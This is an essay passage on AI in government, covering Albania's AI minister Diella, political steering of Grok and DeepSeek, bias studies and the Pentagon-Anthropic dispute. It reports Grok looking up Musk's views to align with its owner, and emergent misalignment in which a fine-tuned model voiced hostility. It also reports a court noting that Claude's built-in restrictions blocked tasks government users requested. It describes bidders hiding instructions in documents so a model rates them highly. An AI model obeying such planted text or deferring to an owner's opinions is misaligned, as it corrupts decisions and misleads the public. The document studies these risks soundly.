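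Engineers can remove some of the instability by asking a model the same question many times and taking the majority answer. If a model recommends restraint in 60% of runs, the majority of 101 independent runs will recommend restraint about 98% of the time. This reduces random variation but not the effect of the briefing's wording, and a different briefing might produce a majority for war just as reliably. Engineers could also average the answers over many briefings, but someone would have to decide which briefings to include and how much weight to give each.

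These experiments put a model in a leader's position and test what it would do, so its answer may be partly an imitation of leaders. They don't directly test whether a model would judge human decisions to be errors, which the argument for machine rule depends on. A more direct test would be to give a model the record of a real decision and ask whether it was a factual, instrumental or value error. The question would then be repeated with different wording, and with and without a warning that this was a test. If the model's findings of factual and instrumental error stayed the same throughout, they would be worth taking seriously. Consistent findings of value error would be harder to interpret, since a model can apply the same moral standard every time simply because its developer trained it to.

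## Albania's AI minister and the agency that runs it

In September 2025 the Albanian government gave the title of minister to an AI system called Diella (Albanian for "sun") and promised it a part in awarding public contracts. Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) calls it the world's first AI system to hold a cabinet-level role. Unlike the simulated wars, this case involves real money and officials, so it offers some evidence about who would control a machine in government.

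Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people find services and obtain documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reproduces the government's figures for Diella's first months, which were 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents bearing its digital stamp.

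Prime Minister Edi Rama, who had just won a fourth term, then moved it into his cabinet. Two presidential decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" for AI. Parliament approved the new government on 18 September, while opposition members shouted and banged on their desks.

### A minister without cousins

The government's argument for Diella is more about motives than intelligence. During the session it played a pre-recorded video of an avatar in traditional Albanian dress. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the avatar disclaimed any personal ambitions or interests and promised decisions free of favouritism, nepotism and corruption. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* quotes a line saying that Diella has no relatives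 to favour, no friends to give contracts to and no emotions to cloud its judgement. The speech also seems to have been written to move listeners, since the avatar complained that being called unconstitutional had hurt.

Rama often calls Albania a country of cousins, where everybody knows somebody and complete fairness is difficult. Corruption in public contracts is a persistent problem there, and the European Commission repeatedly raises it in its annual reports on the country, which hopes to join the European Union by 2030.

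Better reasoning would not stop officials from taking bribes. An official who takes a bribe and picks the worse bid may make no factual or instrumental error, because the choice serves the official's own goals. A cleverer official might just be harder to catch. The government instead offers a decision-maker that would gain nothing from a bribe.

Like any software, Diella has no use for a bribe, but the people who can change it might accept one. Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* reports that Prime Minister Rama jokingly called Diella his daughter and said she was very loyal to her father. A system loyal to the prime minister would be poorly suited to judging tenders in which his allies are bidding.

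Rama has also said that Diella would not govern or make final decisions. In a speech published by the Albanian Council of Ministers, he said that the official commission for each tender would still decide, using information from Diella. By this description, Diella is an adviser with a minister's title, and this is not a case of machine rule.

But a system can shape a decision without making it. If software reads 40 bids and recommends three in a summary, the commission will probably choose one of those three. Recommendations don't always have this much influence. In the Wisconsin bail trial, a computer's recommendation hardly changed what the judge decided. But a commission that knew the bids only through the software's summaries would have much less information with which to question its advice.

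### What Diella does in public tenders

So far Diella seems to do very little. In the same speech, Rama said that Albania was at an advanced stage of moving the whole procurement process to AI, and that a very high share of the work no longer involved people. But ABC Color reports that in September 2026, almost a year after the appointment, journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, the director of the Public Procurement Agency, told them that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications.

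These accounts are hard to reconcile, but Kashta's seems more reliable because she had no obvious reason to understate her own government's progress. Independent observers report no more than she does. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called the system a standard electronic service with a human face and a name. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

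In November 2026 Rama presented a new, centralized procurement model. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risks and prepare paperwork, and firms will no longer have to gather documents for each bid, because Diella will manage a virtual file on every business. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a video for the occasion in which the avatar presented procurement as its new task. The video's usage figures, such as 20,000 interactions a day for the latest version, were for citizen services.

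So nobody can say yet whether Diella judges bids better or more honestly than officials do. A fair test would need many past decisions and a record of how they turned out, which the bail researchers had.

### Who answers for its decisions?

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution or the law. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

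The court did so without ruling on the merits. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) explains that the court can review only general rules in this kind of case, and the contested passages addressed one person, the prime minister. The court also found that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute over the powers of state bodies, because they hadn't identified any of their own powers that the decrees infringed.

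Even so, the judges described Diella as a platform without legal personality that cannot act independently, and found nothing in the decrees to show that it had become a member of the cabinet. Using a technological tool cannot create, extend or transfer a public power. Responsibility for anything done through an AI system stays with the official or body that holds the power by law. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court considers technology no excuse for avoiding that responsibility.

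Two judges dissented because they thought that a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as one was more than a matter of image. The majority's answer means that the title has no legal force, which eases the constitutional concern but is somewhat at odds with the government's publicity.

The court's principle establishes who is responsible for a bad award, but not how that person could have detected it. If a commission approves a ranking that someone has secretly altered, its members are legally responsible, though they may have had no way to check it. A report by KShH and SCiDEV (2025), two Albanian civil-society organizations, found that the country's existing guidance on AI was not binding and had no mechanism for oversight or accountability. The court has since called for a clear legal framework, with human oversight and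 a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organized crime, placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reports that SPAK accused eight people in all. The prosecutors allege that senior agency officials took kickbacks for rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros.

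IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarizes an inquiry into the case by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. The prosecutors say some of the kickbacks were cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

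The most serious allegation is that men using a car with a police siren seized a technology entrepreneur in August 2025, a month before Diella's promotion, according to 24 Ore's *OCCRP*. His company had filed complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. He later said the men put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. Prosecutors suspect that the same criminal group organized the kidnapping.

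These are allegations. By August 2026 the prosecutors had charged several people, but nobody had been indicted, and none of the reports mentions a conviction. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing.

The case damages the argument for Diella, though it doesn't show that Diella itself is corrupt. The government presented Diella as a remedy for officials who rig tenders, and prosecutors now accuse the heads of AKSHI, the agency that runs it, of rigging tenders. AKSHI is also under the prime minister's authority, as BIRN notes in an article republished by the Tirana Times, so he oversees the agency running the system that would check his own government's contracts.

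### Where people could steer the system

If Diella or a similar system does come to evaluate bids, the honesty of the evaluation will depend on a chain of human choices. An invented tender with two bidders shows how much the choice of criteria matters. Each firm gets a quality score out of 100 and a price score, which is the lowest price divided by the firm's own price, times 100. Its total score is a weighted average of the two.

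| Bid | Price | Price score | Quality score | Total if price counts 60% | Total if price counts 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | €1.00 million | 100 | 70 | **88** | 82 |
| Firm B | €1.25 million | 80 | 90 | 84 | **86** |

Firm A wins if price counts for more than half of the score, and Firm B wins if it counts for less. An official who knows roughly what both firms will offer can therefore choose the winner by setting the weight, even though the software calculates the result impartially. A cruder but equally effective method is to require something only Firm B has, such as ten years' experience with a system Firm A has never used, so that Firm A is excluded before scoring.

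Even with the weight fixed at 60%, someone could change the data. If a false report of late deliveries lowers Firm A's quality score from 70 to 55, its total falls from 88 to 82, and Firm B wins with 84. The arithmetic is correct but uses false input, as with the Soviet satellites in 1983. The planned virtual files would increase this danger, because one altered file could harm a firm in every tender it entered. Erjon Curraj, a specialist in digital government whom OCCRP interviewed, thinks the main question is who controls the data and guarantees its integrity. If a language model reads the bids, a bidder could also tamper with the input by hiding an instruction in its documents for the model to rate them highly.

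Software also changes. Alfapress' *New York Times*, a translation of that newspaper's report on the AKSHI case, raises the possibility of someone programming an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. An auditor who examined the system in March would not catch a change made in April, and a change in the underlying model could alter the results even if AKSHI did nothing. One precaution would be to freeze the program before each tender opens and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.

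A losing firm needs somewhere to appeal, and the reviewers need to examine the criteria and the records, not just rerun the same program on the same data. The entrepreneur was allegedly kidnapped to make him drop his complaints. If that is true, appeals were a real obstacle to the scheme, and no scoring system would have protected him.

Someone then decides what the public sees. If the government publishes only the winner's name and total, Firm A can't discover the false report in its file. Rama has promised that every step will be auditable and that anyone will be able to review the process manually, which would help a lot if the government keeps the promise. But bids contain trade secrets, so officials will have a legitimate reason to withhold some of the record, and they could use it as an excuse to withhold more when it suits them.

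The court sensibly wants institutions to be able to suspend a system whose data may be compromised, but this safeguard can be misused. Whoever holds that power could switch the system off just before it reached an inconvenient result and return the decision to a friendly commission.

### What auditable rules could achieve

There is still a good case for the project. Bribery works best where decisions are private and hard to check, because a bribed commission member can claim to have honestly preferred the winning bid. A rule that the government fixes and publishes in advance makes that excuse much harder to use.

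Suppose an official can make €100,000 by rigging a tender, and being caught would be as bad for the official as losing €500,000. Rigging pays, on average, as long as the chance of being caught is below 20%. If members of a commission use their private judgement, the chance may be 5%. If any losing firm can recalculate the scores from published records, it may be 40%, and the bribe is no longer worth taking. The rule has made no one more honest, and nobody has had to design a perfect machine. (The figures are invented, and the second chance would be much lower if the records stayed secret.)

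Rama also argues, reasonably, that many of the failures in the thousands of tenders Albania runs each year come from a lack of expertise rather than corruption. Software that spots a missing document or an inconsistent requirement would correct ordinary factual and instrumental errors. It could also routinely check every contractor for suspicious patterns, such as the strikingly high profits relative to revenue that BIRN found among companies that won AKSHI tenders.

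Much of this argument, though, supports published rules rather than AI, and a spreadsheet could apply the formula in the table. A language model is harder to audit than a spreadsheet, since it may give different answers to the same question. It would be most useful for reading large numbers of documents and flagging problems for people to examine. Rama also cites a European monitoring report that ranked Albania's procurement system first in the Western Balkans. That ranking reflects earlier reforms, since Diella had no established role in tenders when he gave the speech.

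The strongest worry about the plan is that someone who controls the software could corrupt every tender, whereas bribing one commission corrupts only one. Albania has also moved procurement from ministries and main agencies to a single purchasing body, which leaves fewer people to watch but makes each of them more worth bribing. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warned that AI in a system without integrity could become a black box that centralizes power instead of exposing abuses.

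Whether she is right depends largely on institutions outside the software, because an official AI is safer in a country where the authorities can arrest its operators. Prosecutors uncovered the alleged scheme at AKSHI, and Koha cites a European Union report crediting the special prosecution unit created in 2019 with positive results against high-level corruption. Dr Hoxhaj, an expert quoted by The New York Times, was somewhat hopeful because the government had not interfered in the AKSHI investigation.

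### The Emirati cabinet's adviser

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. Its role was to be broader than Diella's, though without the title of minister. It was to analyse cabinet decisions as ministers made them, give technical advice, and advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. Diella's promised task is narrow enough that outsiders could one day check its recommendations against prices and completed contracts. Advice on all government policy is much harder to evaluate, for the same reasons that decisions about war are. The Emirates also have no competitive party politics, so no opposition party could challenge the adviser in court as Albania's did. If ministers follow its advice, the public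 will have difficulty finding out whether the system's analysis persuaded them or its operators had chosen the recommendation.

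## Grok, DeepSeek and the influence of owners and states

Diella has no established role in judging tenders, so nobody can check whether its operators steer its verdicts. Chatbots that answer political questions for the public offer better evidence. Grok and DeepSeek have attracted much of the suspicion of such steering. Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users on his social network X. DeepSeek is a family of models from a Chinese company that has to obey China's rules on political content. If a model's answers about a war or a president simply follow its owner's views, using it to judge politicians only repeats the owner's judgment.

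A model can acquire a political lean in several ways. Its operator can deliberately steer it towards certain views. It can also inherit bias that nobody intended from the text it learned from or the people who rated its answers. Finally, training can produce unplanned values that may not match anyone's opinions. Only deliberate steering fits the claim that the machine's verdicts are really its owner's, but outsiders often find it hard to tell which of these has happened.

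### How an answer gets its politics

Whether a model says the 2003 invasion of Iraq was justified depends partly on its training data. A model trained mostly on American newspapers was trained on more American arguments about the war than Iraqi ones, even if its developer had no view on the matter. Correcting this is slow and expensive because the developer may have to retrain the model.

The next stage is feedback training, in which the politics of the people who rate the model's answers can influence it even if the developer asked them only to reward helpfulness. In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found that feedback-trained models gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off people than earlier models did. In *It's the humans, not the data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) argue that geopolitical bias originates at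 this later stage.

A system prompt is much quicker to change. An employee can add an instruction to stress Saddam Hussein's crimes, and within minutes the model's answers about Iraq change for every user.

Many models search the web before answering. The operator chooses where they search and which sources count as reliable, but the results also depend on what other people have published. The operator can then add a filter that deletes the answer after the model has written it.

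### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the baseless claim that the country's white people are being systematically exterminated. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not say what had happened to the people responsible.

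The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, when users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

Outsiders can't verify xAI's explanation. If it is true, Musk did not order the change, but that would hardly reassure people governed by such a system, because one employee could rewrite its political answers overnight. People noticed within hours because the instruction affected answers about baseball. An instruction that slanted only answers about South Africa might have lasted much longer. xAI has since published Grok's system prompts, which makes such tampering easier to spot, but the prompts don't show the training data or the feedback.

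In early July xAI added a line to Grok's prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line that day and later apologized, blaming a code update that was active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. The update included instructions to be unafraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. By this account, xAI deliberately made Grok blunt but did not intend it to copy users' extremism.

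Grok 4, released the next day, had a different problem. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the visible record of its work showed it searching X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said to align itself with them. xAI then changed the prompt.

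This may be the most worrying of the Grok episodes for machine rule, because perhaps nobody intended it. An inspector who found no mention of the prime minister in an AI minister's instructions would conclude that the system was independent, but it could still identify the prime minister as its boss and look up his opinions before answering.

### When Grok disagreed with Musk

Grok has also contradicted its owner in public, so its verdicts have not simply followed his. In June 2025 a user asked whether the left or the right had committed more political violence in America since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. Musk called this "objectively false", complained that Grok was parroting the legacy media, and said he was working on it.

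Musk's corrections to Grok sometimes worked. In September 2025 The New York Times reported that on 10 July Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk apologized for the "idiotic" response and promised to fix it. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, a frequent concern of Musk's. The newspaper also tested versions of Grok on 41 political questions. By 11 July xAI's updates had shifted its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but its answers on about a third had shifted to the left.

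An owner who dislikes a model's verdict on a particular question can get it changed, sometimes overnight. Changing the model's whole political outlook seems harder, at least with a system prompt. The prompt has to counteract everything the model learned in training, and a general instruction can affect questions its writer never thought about.

### What China requires

China requires political steering by law. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI have required services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also forbid output that incites people to subvert state power, undermines national unity or damages the country's image.

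A technical document from February 2024, which the authorities later developed into a national standard, required developers to keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. In tests, the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of these questions. Developers also needed at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, including some about China's political system, and it could refuse at most 5% of a sample of those. A developer therefore can't comply by making the model refuse all political questions, because it has to give acceptable answers to some of them.

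*China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, published by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, reports that DeepSeek avoids questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and deletes its own answers. The deletions suggest that there is a separate filter, since the model has already written an answer when it disappears. Some of the control is in the model itself, however, so people who download DeepSeek's models get that part too, though they can try to remove it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided.

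The best-known measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, using 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. NIST (2025) reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. That ratio may make the underlying rates sound higher than they are. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2% to 3% for the American models.

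Two months later CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with an expanded set of questions. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and showed very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese.

CAISI is hardly a neutral judge. Its report on DeepSeek called Chinese models "adversary AI" and followed a White House plan to test them for alignment with state narratives, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. The test also looks only for Beijing's talking points, so a model that repeated every claim of the American government could still get a perfect score. The figures therefore measure how closely a model follows Beijing, not how neutral it is. They could still be accurate,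 and China's published rules give good reason to expect them. CAISI's published results for DeepSeek V4 in 2026 cover five fields, from cyber operations to mathematics, none of them political.

### What the United States requires

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay the cost of taking the model out of service. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025.

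The American order is much narrower than the Chinese rules because it covers the models the government buys, while China's rules cover the models the public may use. An American company can sell other customers a model with any political slant, and no American rule requires the model to refuse questions about a massacre.

But the order also lets a government decide what counts as ideology. The only dogma it names is "diversity, equity and inclusion", in which it includes ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A developer who wanted federal contracts would have good reason to worry more about a left-wing lean in its models than a right-wing one. The later dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over Claude also showed that government purchasing can put strong pressure on a developer.

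Before the American order existed, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* that nobody can define ideological neutrality well enough to enforce it, which leaves rules requiring it open to political abuse. They recommended requiring developers to disclose their design choices. The order includes some neutrality requirements and some disclosure requirements.

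### Do models share the politics of their makers?

Buyl and colleagues tested 19 models from companies in the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in each of the six official UN languages it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positively the writer seemed to view the person. This is a more natural test than a questionnaire because the model never had to state an opinion directly.

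The results broadly matched popular expectations. American models answering in English were more favourable than Chinese models answering in Chinese to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, differed from the other models when answering in French and Spanish.

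The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Buyl and colleagues say that they didn't try to identify the causes of the differences, because most companies reveal too little about how they make their models. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from how models rate rather than how they describe. And the results within America don't fit the owners very well. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures than Grok was, but the models of OpenAI and Anthropic were close to Grok, although Musk often attacks rival chatbots as woke. (This was Grok 1.5, long before the updates of July 2025.)

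The language of the question can also affect the answer. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, asked four models to write letters, reports and other texts about 60 political issues. Each model received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the stance of each text, after the researchers had checked its classifications against 500 texts labelled by people. The table combines the texts classified as mostly or entirely critical.

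| Model (country) | On China, in English | On China, in Chinese | On the US, in English | On the US, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (US) | 33.4% | 17.9% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 39.7% | 32.6% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 34.1% | 14.8% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3 (China) | 27.1% | 10.8% | 19.0% | 30.4% |

When prompted in English, DeepSeek was as critical of China as GPT-4o mini. When prompted in Chinese, all four models, including the American ones, became less critical of China, which suggests that they inherited a bias from Chinese text. Only the Chinese models became more critical of the United States. Across all the issues, Lim and Röttger found that the language of the prompt affected a model's stance slightly more than its country of origin, although origin usually mattered more on American issues.

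In Chinese models, bias inherited from training text is hard to separate from state control. Decades of censorship have shaped Chinese text, so a developer can pass on the state's views without adding any instruction. Sudden changes are better evidence of steering, because a model's training text doesn't change by itself after release. Lim and Röttger mention that DeepSeek at first answered questions about Tiananmen Square candidly and later began to refuse.

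### Votes in the Security Council

In *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models side with their home country, for example whether Chinese models favour China. They used records of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution by voting against it. They gave four models 66 draft resolutions that had failed between 2013 and 2024, and told each model to vote as each permanent member in turn. The table shows how often each country voted against the drafts and how often the models did so on its behalf, averaged over three runs.

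| Votes against | Actual | GPT-4o mini (US) | Llama 3.3 (US) | Mistral Small (France) | Qwen 2.5 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 2 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 32 | 63 | 28.7 | 18.7 | 13 |
| China | 12 | 46.3 | 8.3 | 0 | 1 |

Choi and colleagues treat a vote in favour as more positive, so the low figures for the three Western countries look like a Western lean. But three of the four models also cast too few votes against on behalf of Russia and China, so much of their error may be a general reluctance to vote no. The exception is GPT-4o mini, which portrayed Russia and China as far more obstructive than they were.

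Their other tests are better evidence of a Western lean. Choi and colleagues asked the models to rank the five countries by their relevance to topics such as chemical weapons, and checked whether the reasons given were favourable. Every model, including the Chinese model Qwen, gave both Russia and China negative scores in all seven categories. The Western countries mostly received positive scores. But when the models had to choose which of two countries was more irresponsible, they often chose the United States, and only Russia did worse overall.

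Other studies also found that models don't always favor their home countries' positions. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), models judged rival national accounts of historical events, and even Russian and Chinese models rated the American and British positions valid more often than the Soviet or Chinese ones. The most likely explanation is that the models inherited this bias from English-language text, which developers everywhere rely on heavily.

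Calling any of this bias requires a standard of comparison. Choi and colleagues define bias as the gap between a country's real behaviour and the model's picture of it. This works for votes but not for irresponsibility, because there is no agreed record of it. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, tried to supply the missing standard with reference rankings based on voting behaviour, and again found a lean towards the Western members. One of their new tests is doubtful. They took resolutions that had passed, told the models to imagine that one permanent member had vetoed them, and asked which member it was. The models mostly chose Russia, which the researchers count as bias because no member had vetoed these resolutions. But Russia voted against more of the 66 failed drafts than any other permanent member, so an unbiased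 forecaster might well guess Russia too.

Choi and colleagues also tested two models that reason at length before answering, and these predicted most countries' votes better than the other models did. DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate of the six for every country except Russia, so a Chinese model was the best at predicting American votes. Some national bias therefore behaves like a factual error and shrinks as reasoning improves, which gives defenders of machine rule some encouragement. But a model can predict a veto correctly without being able to judge whether the veto was right.

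### Values that nobody chose

Some researchers think that models also develop values of their own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred. They then tested whether the choices fitted a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, always giving the preferred outcome the higher number. The choices of more capable models fitted better. The researchers also used such choices to calculate how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

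OpenAI, an American company, is unlikely to have wanted this. In the earlier example of a war, w was the weight of a foreign civilian's life relative to a citizen's, and the war was a mistake if w exceeded 0.25. If an American president asked a model with these values about a war that would kill Japanese civilians, w would be about 10, which neither the president nor the model's owner would have chosen.

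Critics doubt that such answers reveal values. A model that has to choose between two groups of people can't answer that their lives count equally, so a slight habit of wording could look like a moral ranking. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to value surveys changed with the format of the question. Jensen and colleagues cite another study in which survey answers became closer to random when the researchers shuffled the options.

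Larger models chose more consistently, which pure randomness would not explain, so Mazeika and colleagues have probably found a real pattern. That pattern may not guide a model's actions, however. It could also come from the training text or the raters rather than originate in the model, in which case it is an inherited bias that nobody had noticed.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a clearer example of unintended values. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples had nothing to do with politics. Afterwards the model gave hostile or dangerous answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes described killing its opponents.

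A government that wanted a machine's advice would need different checks for these problems. Publishing the system prompt and recording every change to it would reveal the crudest attempts to steer the machine's answers. Comparing those answers with the answers of models from other companies and countries could reveal a bias peculiar to one operator, but not a bias that all the models had inherited from the same English-language text, because their answers would agree.

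## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the values built into a military AI

The company that trains a model and the customer that uses it may want different things from it. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over who decides what a military AI may do. A senior official then complained that Claude came with policy preferences of its own. The dispute went to court, so the public can read many of the related emails and sworn statements.

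### From "all lawful uses" to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. These facts appear in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

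That autumn the Pentagon demanded Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that usually applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

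Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two laws. The same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

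Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the designation under the other law on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

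The emails between Amodei and Michael came out on 30 June and attracted wide attention in early July. Constantin (2026) concluded in *Anthropic* that the two men were arguing about who decides how the military uses AI, rather than about access to Claude. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that Lin said at a July hearing that the record had "gotten worse for the government".

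### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond first. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so.

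The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic replied that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot access it or see what users ask it, and can change Claude's behaviour only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon tests first. The government did not rebut these claims, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage when they were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

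The judge did not decide who was right about surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers, and National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* notes that the ruling does not require anyone to keep using Claude.

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk. The judges observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. They also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions on regulating AI.

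The rulings conflict on why the government acted, but they also rest on different laws. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as finding that the law it applied "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a refusal on grounds of conscience can be as much of a risk as a malicious one. This makes some sense from the point of view of a soldier who needs an answer and doesn't get it, whatever the reason. But most suppliers restrict their products somehow, and Anthropic argues that the ruling could apply to every government contractor.

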